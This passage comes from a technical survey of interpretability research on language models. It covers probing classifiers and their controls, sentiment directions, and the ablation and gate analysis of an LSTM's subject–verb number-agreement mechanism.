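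The closest work was on networks trained directly on sentiment labels. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) adapted a method that passes a network's output score backwards, layer by layer, and divides it among the inputs, adding a rule for the multiplications in an LSTM's gates. The method gives each word in a sentence a score, which can show that a certain adjective drove the prediction, but not by what mechanism. Other work, including *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), described how the whole state of such classifiers moves along a line as evidence accumulates.

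### From a neuron to a direction

Transformers also represent sentiment, though not in one unit. An LSTM's gates favour single coordinates, but nothing in a transformer's residual stream does, so researchers look for a direction, which is a weighted sum of many coordinates. The sentiment neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, searched for such a direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers. They computed it from short template reviews in five ways, and the results largely agreed. They then ran the tests that had not been done on the sentiment neuron. In one Pythia model they erased the direction at every word and in every layer, using SST sentences that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent, where guessing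 would give 50. Erasing random directions changed accuracy by less than one per cent.

They also made some progress towards level 4. In the smallest GPT-2, they identified nine attention heads (the components that move information between positions) that together complete a template review with a fitting word. Some heads read the adjective and the verb directly. Others collect the sentiment at a neutral word further on, where later heads read it. Commas played a similar part in Pythia on real sentences, where erasing the direction at commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points. This resembles the sentiment neuron's large updates at the ends of phrases, though nobody has shown that the two have the same cause. The circuit covers one rigid template, and Tigges and colleagues left open how the model reverses sentiment after a negation. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*,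 later located that step by patching. The first four of GPT-2's twelve layers respond to sentiment words largely regardless of context. The last four take account of negation and sarcasm, which Hatua had expected the middle layers to do.

Newer tests suggest that a single direction captures only part of how models represent sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of the same events in different tones and for different audiences. In the open model families Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference between the representations of positive and negative versions pointed in almost the same direction in every tone. For individual pairs, however, this shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference. Part of the remainder varied systematically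 with tone and audience.

The old confusion between what can be read from a model's activations and what the model uses has also persisted. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), erasing an axis from pleasant to unpleasant in three language models lowered the accuracy of a separate sentiment classifier trained on their activations, while erasing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. This shows that the classifier relied on the axis, but it is little evidence about whether the models use it to produce their own answers.

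Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested separately whether sentiment can be read from a model's activations and whether the model uses that information. They extracted directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen models, and probes using only these directions classified the sentiment of tweets with 89 and 91 per cent accuracy. They then erased the directions and had the models classify tweets themselves. As a control, they erased random sets of directions, scaled to change the activations by the same amount. Erasing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than erasing the random ones, and on film reviews the difference was not statistically significant. Khan and colleagues erased directions in a single layer, whereas Tigges and colleagues erased them in all layers, which may explain part of the gap between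 their results.

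## Probing hidden states with classifiers

Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron with a probe, but most researchers who probed LSTMs wanted to know what information the whole hidden state contained.

### How a probe is built

Researchers first freeze the trained network so that its weights no longer change. They run it over labelled sentences, for example ones in which linguists have marked every word's part of speech, and save the hidden state at each word. They then train a separate classifier to predict the label from the saved state, and test it on sentences that it has not seen. The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

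```
p = softmax(A·h + b)
```

Here h is the hidden state, A is a table with one row of weights per label, and b holds one constant per label. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For 650 units and 45 parts of speech, A has 29,250 weights. Many researchers instead use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can combine units in more complicated ways. Much of the later argument about probing was over how much of such a probe's result comes from its own computation rather than from the hidden state.

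### Length, words and order

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) probed for basic properties of sentences. Using a million Wikipedia sentences, they trained LSTMs to compress each sentence into a single vector and a second LSTM to reproduce the sentence from that vector. They then trained MLP probes on 150,000 sentences and tested them on 25,000 others. One probe predicted which of eight length ranges the sentence fell into. Another also took a word's vector and predicted whether that word was in the sentence. A third took two words from the sentence and predicted which came first.

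With enough units, the probe identified a sentence's length range correctly 82 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 20.1 per cent for always guessing the most common range. The word-order probe reached 91 per cent accuracy with 1,000 units, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The word-content probe did best at 750 units and got worse at 1,000, although the second LSTM reproduced sentences better at 1,000. Adi and colleagues suspected that the larger second LSTM could fill in more of the words by itself.

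They ran the same tests on a much cruder representation, the average of the sentence's word vectors. An average is the same whatever order the words come in, yet the probe still got the order right 70 per cent of the time. When they removed the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two words, accuracy fell by only about 3 points, because the probe had learned that some English words tend to come before others. The LSTM's 91 per cent is still a good result, but it should be compared with about 67 per cent rather than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

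### Choosing between two algorithms

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema used probes to find out which procedure a network follows. They called these probes diagnostic classifiers, a name many later papers use. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, they trained GRUs with only 15 units to read bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and give the result.

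They considered two procedures. The recursive one works out the inner brackets first and stores the unfinished outer results for later. The cumulative one keeps a running total, adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives, and stores only the signs it will need when a bracket closes. Both give the right answer, but their intermediate values differ:

| After reading | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | last bracket |
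|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| Cumulative | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict the recursive values from the hidden state and another to predict the cumulative values. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.52 for the recursive procedure and 0.95 for the cumulative one. A third probe predicted whether the next number should be added or subtracted, with 93 per cent accuracy on expressions of this length.

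This is good evidence against the recursive procedure, but weaker evidence for the cumulative one. The cumulative probe did badly on expressions whose brackets all close at the end. These should have been easy, because a program following the cumulative procedure would never need its stored signs there. The probe's predictions also changed smoothly where the true values jump. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly approximates the cumulative procedure. It may instead follow a third procedure with similar intermediate values, since researchers can only probe for procedures they have thought of.

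### Correcting an LSTM in mid-sentence

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) went beyond reading a property from hidden states and also changed it. They studied how an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units makes a verb agree with its subject. For each test sentence, they checked whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

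Researchers trained probes to predict from the model's internal values whether the verb should be singular or plural. The probe on the upper layer's hidden state was right 90 per cent of the time when the model went on to choose the correct verb form, and 62 per cent of the time when it chose the wrong one. In the sentences the model got wrong, the information about number was often already faulty at the subject, before any other noun could have interfered.

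Probes trained at the subject also worked poorly on the words that followed, but probes trained on one of those later words worked on the others. The LSTM apparently stores grammatical number in one form at the subject and in another between the subject and the verb. Someone who had trained a probe only at the subject might have concluded that the model soon lost this information.

Giulianelli and colleagues then stopped the model just after the subject and applied a probe to the hidden state and the cell state of each layer. They calculated the probe's error E, compared with the correct label, and moved the state a small step in the direction that reduced it:

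```
h ← h − 0.5 · ∂E/∂h
```

They changed the cell state in the same way and let the model process the rest of the sentence without further changes. The model's accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on natural sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense sentences made by replacing the words with random ones of the same grammatical kind. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model had originally scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". The change lowered the score of "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44 and hardly affected that of "suggests", so the correct form now scored higher. Probes on the gates at later words also became more accurate, although they had not changed the gates directly.

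This is level 3 evidence, and stronger than most probing studies provide. However, the test set had only 41 natural sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so the net gains were 3 and 18 sentences. The researchers also supplied the correct answer, since every step went towards the known label. They reported no comparison with random steps of the same size, though there is no particular reason to expect random steps to favour the correct verb. The experiment shows that the model's choice of verb depends on something close to what the probe detects, but not how the model stores grammatical number or brings it to the verb.

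### Good scores from untrained networks

Most probing studies included no intervention and relied on accuracy alone. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, showed how misleading this can be by probing LSTMs with random, untrained weights. Their MLP probes predicted parts of speech and supertags, a set of 1,327 much finer labels that almost determine how a sentence's words fit together. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for the first LSTM layer of the trained model and of the better of two untrained networks. The trained model is a pair of language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, trained on 63 million sentences.

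| | Parts of speech, all probe data | Parts of speech, 1% of it | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent label | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Trained language model | 96.7 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 83.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the labelled data, the untrained network was only 3 points behind on parts of speech. It had learned no grammar, but its state still mixes the current word with its neighbours in a way that a probe can partly undo. Zhang and Bowman suggested that, with enough labelled examples, the probe memorises which combinations of words go with which labels. They tested this by training probes to name a neighbouring word, and the untrained networks did better than all the trained ones.

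With 1 per cent of the probe's training data, the untrained network scored 20 points below the trained language model on parts of speech, and did worse than choosing each word's most frequent label. So training had taught the language model something about grammar. Most of this difference had not shown up when the probe was trained on all the data.

### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a direct way to measure how much a probe can memorise. For their control task, they gave each word a random part of speech, kept it the same in every sentence, and trained the probe to predict it. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

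They applied this to ELMo, a widely used language model built from two layers of LSTMs that read in both directions. For a linear probe on the first layer, selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. For an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, it was 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The MLP was 0.1 points more accurate on real parts of speech, but it could learn almost any labels, so its high score reveals little about ELMo. Other cases show that accuracy and selectivity can rank networks differently:

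| States | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer are less accurate than probes on its first and hardly more accurate than probes on an untrained LSTM, but they are the most selective of all. Hewitt and Liang took this to mean that these probes rely less on recognising individual words and more on something the network has learned about grammar.

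*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that random labels are not a fair control, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in a control task. Researchers also disagreed more fundamentally about what probes should measure. If a hidden state preserves the whole sentence, it contains all the sentence's information about grammar, and a strong enough probe could extract it. On this view, researchers who want to estimate how much information is present should use the strongest probe available. Those who want to know how accessible the information is should limit the probe or report its complexity along with its accuracy. Belinkov's review of the debate, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), recommends choosing the measure according to the question.

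### What a probe score supports

Even a selective probe can detect information that the network does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained LSTMs to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still distinguished past from present tense with 78.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.4 per cent when the network was trained on the same amount of text with mixed tenses.

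Much of this information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to 62.9 and 63.9 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In an artificial task, the networks even encoded whether a randomly inserted letter was present, though less so when they had fewer units, so a large hidden state apparently has room for information that the network never needs.

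Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested the link between probes and behaviour by removing properties from BERT, a transformer. They trained a linear probe for a property, erased the directions it used, and repeated this until little of the property was left. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much BERT's word predictions worsened once the property was removed. This result and that of Giulianelli and colleagues can both be right, because Giulianelli and colleagues tested the choice of verb form, for which grammatical number is essential. Their success does not mean that every readable property matters.

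A high score, checked against an untrained network and a control task, is evidence only that training has made the property easier for this kind of classifier to read from the states, not that the network uses it. A low score doesn't prove that the property is absent. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points to small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store the symbols in a nonlinear "onion" form, which a linear probe could miss.

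Probes also don't show how the network computes its hidden states. Once those states are on disk, a researcher could delete the network and still train the probe. A linear probe for singular or plural on one 650-unit layer needs only 651 numbers, and none of them comes from the roughly 6.8 million weights that the two LSTM layers use to compute their states. The arithmetic study came closest to describing an algorithm, but it did not identify the weights that add a number to the running total or flip its sign. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) switched off single units in the same LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues had corrected. Their paper, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, described diagnostic classifiers as giving only indirect evidence about mechanisms.

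### The same disputes over newer models

After transformers replaced recurrent networks, many new researchers came to language models from computer vision or from outside machine learning, often without knowing this literature. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they repeated many of its methods and its debates about correlation and causation. Linear probes are still common, as are sparse autoencoders, which are trained without labels to express a network's activations as a combination of a few recurring features. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the old criticisms apply to both, especially that a readable feature may have no effect on the model's behaviour.

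*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into sparse-autoencoder features and switched off groups of them. The features most closely aligned with the probe were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. Switching off features chosen for both their alignment and how active they were changed the answers 17.6 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as choosing by alignment alone.

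Researchers also still use control tasks. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies them to transformers and to Mamba. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Such a probe could succeed just by recognising a state's position in the reasoning, so the control task gives all states at the same position the same random label.

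Interventions do not automatically avoid the problem of untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines a causal method that maps a network's internal states to the variables of a proposed algorithm, then tests the match by intervening. It proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under mild conditions any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks. Restricting the mapping to linear functions prevents this, but is useful only if the network stores the variables linearly.

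## Ablation and the number-agreement mechanism

In "the boy near the cars greets", the verb is singular because it agrees with its subject, "boy", even though the plural noun "cars" is closer. A noun like "cars", which comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor. A language model passes the number-agreement test if it gives the correct verb form ("greets") a higher probability than the incorrect one ("greet"), so random guessing would pass half the time.

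Giulianelli and colleagues used this test when they corrected an LSTM mid-sentence. Lakretz and colleagues examined the same LSTM one unit at a time, and probably came closer to identifying a circuit than anyone else studying language LSTMs in those years.

### What the networks scored

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) introduced the test in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They trained an LSTM with 50 units directly to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. It was wrong in only 0.83 per cent of cases. This low error rate partly reflects how easy most sentences are, since a network given only the common nouns of each sentence was wrong in just 4.2 per cent. The gap was much wider in the rare sentences with four attractors before the verb, where the full network made 17.6 per cent errors and networks given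 only nouns made up to 84 per cent.

LSTMs trained only to predict the next word did much worse. One of the same size got 6.78 per cent of sentences wrong overall and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A Google language model with two layers of 8,192 units chose the wrong verb in 28.5 per cent of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network does not learn enough about syntax from predicting words.

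Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) came to the opposite conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained LSTM language models with two layers of 650 units on Wikipedia text in four languages, then tested the models on sentences with at least three words between the two words that had to agree. They also made nonsense sentences, like those Giulianelli and colleagues used to test their correction, so that a model could not rely on which words usually occur together. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

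| | Ordinary sentences | Nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English LSTM | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Hebrew LSTM | 94.7 | 80.8 |
| Italian LSTM | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| Russian LSTM | 96.1 | 88.8 |
| Italian speakers | 94.5 | 88.4 |

The Italian model was less than 3 points behind the Italian speakers on both kinds of sentence. English had the lowest scores, but its test set contained only 41 ordinary sentences. On Linzen's much larger set, the English model made far fewer errors than Google's and came close to the LSTM trained directly on the task.

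Gulordava and colleagues attributed their result to careful tuning but did not establish which differences mattered. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) also found that LSTMs learn agreement if they have enough capacity. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, since Google's model was far larger than Gulordava's.

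### Syntax or a shortcut

Researchers disagreed about what these scores meant. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) takes the networks' success on nonsense sentences to show that they extract fairly abstract syntactic rules. Linzen and Leonard (2018) were more sceptical in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*. They found that relative clauses, such as "that the boys like", made networks err more often but people less often. Additional attractors also increased the networks' errors but not people's.

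Nonsense sentences rule out shortcuts based on meaning, but not those based on word order, such as giving the verb the same number as the first noun. This rule gives the right verb in every sentence of the form "the boy near the cars greets", so a perfect score on such sentences could not show whether a network had learned grammar or only the rule. Researchers could also try to settle the question by looking inside the network.

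### Switching off each unit in turn

Linzen and colleagues had already plotted the activity of some units in their 50-unit network. One unit held the grammatical number of the first noun through phrases like "the toy of the boys". In "the toy that the boys", where the next verb must agree with "boys", it switched to the number of the second noun. This is level 1 evidence, and it comes from a network trained on the agreement task itself.

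Lakretz and colleagues instead studied Gulordava's English language model, which had learned agreement only as a by-product of predicting words. They fixed one unit's activation at zero, ran the agreement tests, and repeated this for each of the 1,300 units. They generated most of their test sentences from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Two units stood out, both in the second layer. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent, and a dash marks a drop of less than 10 per cent.

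| Example | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |

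Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. When an attractor came between the subject and the verb, removing the relevant unit reduced the model's accuracy to roughly chance. None of the other 1,298 units consistently had this effect when ablated, so those ablations served as the control that was missing when Radford and colleagues overwrote the sentiment neuron.

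The controlled templates were important for finding both units. On Linzen's Wikipedia sentences, removing unit 776 cut accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but removing unit 988 had no similar effect.

The model still handled "the boys greet" without either unit, so it had to store number elsewhere too. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the subject's number from all the other units when the subject appeared, then applied it to later words. The probe worked for the next few words but became systematically wrong at an attractor, because the other units had switched to the new noun's number.

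Lakretz and colleagues identified ten short-range units in the second layer. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten did. The model therefore stores number in two ways. The short-range units follow the latest noun, while units 776 and 988 keep the number of the subject. These two units almost always held the right number, even when the model chose the wrong verb. The researchers suspected that the short-range units interfered in those cases, but they did not test this.

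### From the subject to the verb

To find out how the two units keep their information past an attractor, Lakretz and colleagues recorded their gates at every word. Here is the pattern for unit 988, the singular unit, in "the boy near the cars greets":

| Word just read | Input gate | Forget gate | Effect on the cell state |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | open | shut | the old value goes and a negative value comes in |
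| near | partly open | open | the negative value stays |
| the | shut | open | the negative value stays |
| cars | shut | open | the value stays, and the output gate opens |

When the model reads "cars", the gates are set as they are in the toy cell between two quotation marks, so the stored value hardly changes. The output gate opens after "cars" because the model has to predict the verb next. If the subject is plural, the input gate of unit 988 stays closed and unit 776 stores the number in the same way.

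The mechanism departs from the simplest possible solution only in its input gate, which does not close completely at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculated that this helps with compound nouns such as "computer programs", where the second noun determines the number.

Lakretz and colleagues also examined the weights from units 988 and 776 to the output layer, which scores each of 50,000 words. Unit 988 represents a singular subject by a negative value, and its weights to singular verb forms are also negative. Their product is positive, so the stored value raises the score of "greets". The weights to plural forms make up a separate group. Unit 776 has the corresponding arrangement for plural verbs. They found no such separation between singular and plural forms in the weights of two arbitrary units they checked for comparison.

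### Unit 1150 and the gates

Whatever opens and shuts these gates at the right words must depend on the structure of the sentence, so Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track that structure. They trained a linear model to predict from the hidden state how many phrases were still unfinished at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", for example, this number rises to six at "teachers" and falls to two at "are". The predictions accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation, and a small set of units had exceptionally large weights in the model.

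One of them, unit 1150, became more active between the subject and its verb, and its activity dropped sharply afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own noun and verb separated the two. Its connections to the number units were unusually strong. The next table shows how many standard deviations the weight of each connection lay from the average recurrent weight into the same gate, after scaling each weight by the sending unit's maximum activity.

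| Weight from unit 1150 | To the input gate | To the forget gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 776 | −16.2 | +8.1 |
| Unit 988 | −7.2 | +11.2 |

While unit 1150 is positive, these weights push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep the number they have stored. When it turns negative after the verb, it pushes the gates the other way, and the number units can store the number of a new subject. The two number units also inhibit each other. When one is storing a number, its weights push both gates of the other towards 0, which helps keep the other empty.

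The causal evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. Removing all the syntax units together lowered accuracy on sentences with a noun between the subject and the verb, in most cases significantly more than removing random sets of the same size. But switching off unit 1150 by itself, in the first search, did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, as it should have if the number units' gates depended on that unit alone. Other units probably help to control the gates, and the weights alone do not show how much each contributes.

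### How much of a circuit this is

Lakretz and colleagues call the three units the central part of a "neural circuit". The ablations of units 776 and 988 are strong level 3 evidence. The weights from unit 1150 to the gates of those two units, and from those two units to the verb forms, take the account part of the way to level 4. Researchers therefore had some circuit-level understanding of LSTMs before transformers took over the field. By 2019 they had a partial circuit for one grammatical behaviour in a language model that nobody had trained specifically for it. The 2020 review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* describes work of this kind as bringing the field "close to a mechanistic understanding" of agreement in LSTMs, which seems accurate.

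The largest gap is that Lakretz and colleagues did not trace what makes unit 1150 rise at a subject and fall after the matching verb, although recognising those two moments is most of the grammatical problem. They also did not follow the number of "boy" from the input through the first layer to the number units. Each gate of a number unit takes in 650 values from the first layer and 650 from the second, and they singled out only a handful of these connections. They did not change any weights to check that the gates responded as the account predicts. However, Saphra and Wiegreffe pointed out that a definition that requires the complete path would also exclude most early circuit work on transformers.

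Two later studies of the same LSTM identified some of the early steps in the number-agreement mechanism. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021), De Cao, Schmid and colleagues objected that removing units one at a time misses units that work in combination, and that setting a unit to zero does not necessarily disable it. They used gradient-based training to find the smallest set of units, and the values to give them, that would make the model prefer the other verb form. Changing about three units at every word reversed the model's choice in 99.3 per cent of sentences. The search found unit 776 and two first-layer units in all 25 runs, and unit 988 in 44 per cent of them.

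They then intervened only at the subject. Changing an average of five units there reversed 88.8 per cent of the choices, and all of these units were in the first layer. De Cao and colleagues suggested that these units start the memory that other units then maintain. This fits well with Lakretz and colleagues' account, but De Cao and colleagues did not trace the weights between the two groups of units.

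In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) complicated the explanation based on a singular unit. They split each internal value of the LSTM into a part that came from chosen words and a part that came from everything else, and calculated which verb each part favoured. When they isolated the contribution of the biases in the gates and the candidate, it favoured the singular verb in 98.8 per cent of sentences like "the boy near the cars" and in all sentences like "the boys near the car". When they left the biases out and kept only what came from the subject, accuracy remained at 100 per cent for the "boys" sentences but fell to 60.5 per cent for the "boy" sentences.

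The model thus defaults to singular verbs and predicts a plural verb only with evidence from the subject. Word frequency does not explain this, since the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text. The finding is compatible with the ablation of unit 988, because some of the default may pass through that unit. Jumelet and colleagues did not break their results down by unit, so it is unclear how much of what unit 988 stores comes from the subject and how much from the biases.

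### Other networks and another language

Some evidence suggests that the mechanism is not an accident of one training run. Lakretz and colleagues report in a footnote, without figures, that their key findings held in English models with different random starting weights and settings. De Cao and colleagues trained five more English models and had to change 4.7 units on average at the subject to reverse the verb's number, about as many as before.

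*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough replication. It examined Gulordava's Italian LSTM and 19 more trained with different random starting weights but otherwise identical. In 19 of the 20 models, the gates of the most important unit for number worked as they did in English, storing the subject's number, blocking the attractor's and keeping the stored value until the verb. But in seven of these models, a single unit stored both singular and plural, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one, whereas the English model used two units.

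The Italian models also depended less on any one unit. In Gulordava's Italian model, removing the most important unit, 815, lowered accuracy from 94 to 75 per cent for plural subjects with a singular attractor, but only from 98 to 95 per cent for singular subjects with a plural attractor. No single ablation reduced any of the 20 models to chance. For plural subjects, removing the two most important units did so on average, and every model reached chance with fewer than four removed. With more units removed, accuracy on these sentences fell to about 10 per cent because the models nearly always chose the singular, the same default that Jumelet and colleagues found in English.

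A similar mechanism handled gender, which Italian adjectives have to match. Removing three units brought accuracy on gender close to chance. Lakretz and colleagues lacked the resources to search for syntax units in Italian, but assumed that similar units existed because the models handled agreement well. The storage part of the mechanism is therefore well replicated, but the evidence for the part that controls its timing comes mainly from the one English model.

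### Two subjects at once

If a model has only one or two units that can carry a number past an attractor, it should also have trouble when it has to remember the number of two subjects at once, as in "the son that the girls near the father love avoids". The number units hold the singular of "son" until "avoids", which leaves the model no reliable way to keep the plural of "girls" past the attractor "father" to its verb, "love".

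Lakretz and colleagues tested the Italian model on 4,096 sentences of this kind. It scored well above chance on the outer verb. When the two subjects differed in number, it usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, and so scored below chance on that verb. In shorter sentences such as "the son that the girls love avoids", where no attractor separates the inner subject from its verb, the model stayed above chance on the inner verb, presumably with the help of the short-range units. This test is more demanding than ablation because it checks the account's predictions of errors on a type of sentence that was not used to find the units.

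The experiment is also evidence in the dispute over shortcuts, because the model seems to follow a structural rule rather than one based only on word order. The rule is something like "agree with the earliest subject that still lacks a verb", and it fails when one long dependency sits inside another. A model that always copied the number of the first noun would also fail on the inner verb, but it would fail on "the son says that the girls near the father know" as well, and the Italian model made almost no errors on such sentences. The Italian model's number unit returned to near zero after "says" and then stored the number of the second subject.

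People also find these sentences hard. Lakretz and colleagues asked 61 native Italian speakers to spot agreement errors in them. When the subjects differed in number, the participants missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, as the model's mechanism would suggest. Unlike the model, they remained slightly above chance on the inner verb, and adding an attractor before it did not significantly worsen their performance.

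## Describing whole recurrent networks on small tasks

Lakretz and colleagues explained part of one behaviour in a network that had learned many. Other researchers trained each recurrent network on a single small task, such as remembering three bits or classifying reviews, and tried to describe everything that happens inside it.

### Fixed points and memory

A recurrent network's update can be written as hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). Its fixed points are the states h* for which F(h*, x) = h* as long as the input x stays constant. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed that these points, and the movement of the state around them, could reveal how a trained network computes. To find them, they took a state that the network had passed through during its task and measured how far one update would move it:

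```
q = ½ · |F(h, x) − h|²
```

They then adjusted the state, keeping the weights fixed, until q was close to zero, and repeated this from many starting states. This search finds both stable and unstable fixed points, whereas running the network until it settles would find only stable ones. It also finds slow points, where the state moves so little that the drift hardly matters over the length of the task.

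Close to a fixed point, the update is approximately linear. If the state is a small displacement d away from h*, then

```
dₜ ≈ J · dₜ₋₁
```

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each unit's next value changes when each unit's current value changes slightly. Along certain directions, called eigenvectors, J only multiplies the displacement by a number, the eigenvalue λ. After t steps the displacement along such a direction is λᵗ times its original size. (Sussillo and Barak's own networks changed continuously instead of in steps, and there the eigenvalue of a lasting memory is near 0 instead of near 1.)

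Suppose a word pushes the state along one of these directions and 50 uninformative words follow. If the direction's eigenvalue is 0.99, about 60 per cent of the push survives (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). If it is 0.9, only about half a per cent survives (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). A direction's time constant is the number of steps until about 37 per cent of a push is left, and it can be calculated from the eigenvalue with the formula that Mahto and colleagues used for forget gates. A forget gate belongs to one cell, but an eigenvector can span all the units, so this method can detect a memory that no single unit holds.

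One of Sussillo and Barak's networks, with 1,000 units, had to remember three bits. A brief pulse of +1 or −1 on one of three inputs set the corresponding output, which had to keep that value until the next pulse on the same input and ignore pulses on the other two. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the others were saddle points, which repel the state along one direction and attract it along all the others. To check whether saddle points controlled the switch from one memory to another, Sussillo and Barak raised the strength of one input pulse in small increments from 0 to 1. The state came closer and closer to a saddle point before it switched to the new memory.

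Another network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two input pulses. Its slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet that represented the two remembered numbers. Sussillo and Barak replaced the network's update with the linear approximation at the nearest slow point and compared the results. For pulses of up to about 1 in size, the typical error was about 0.08 for storing a new pulse and about 0.27 for moving the previous pulse to its new place. This is a test at level 5 because the description had to predict the network's states, and its predictions were only roughly accurate. Sussillo and Barak called their tasks "intentionally simple" and left open whether the method would work on harder ones.

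### A line that stores sentiment

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs, plain recurrent networks and one other gated design on labelled reviews. Unlike the network with the sentiment neuron, these networks learned only to classify.

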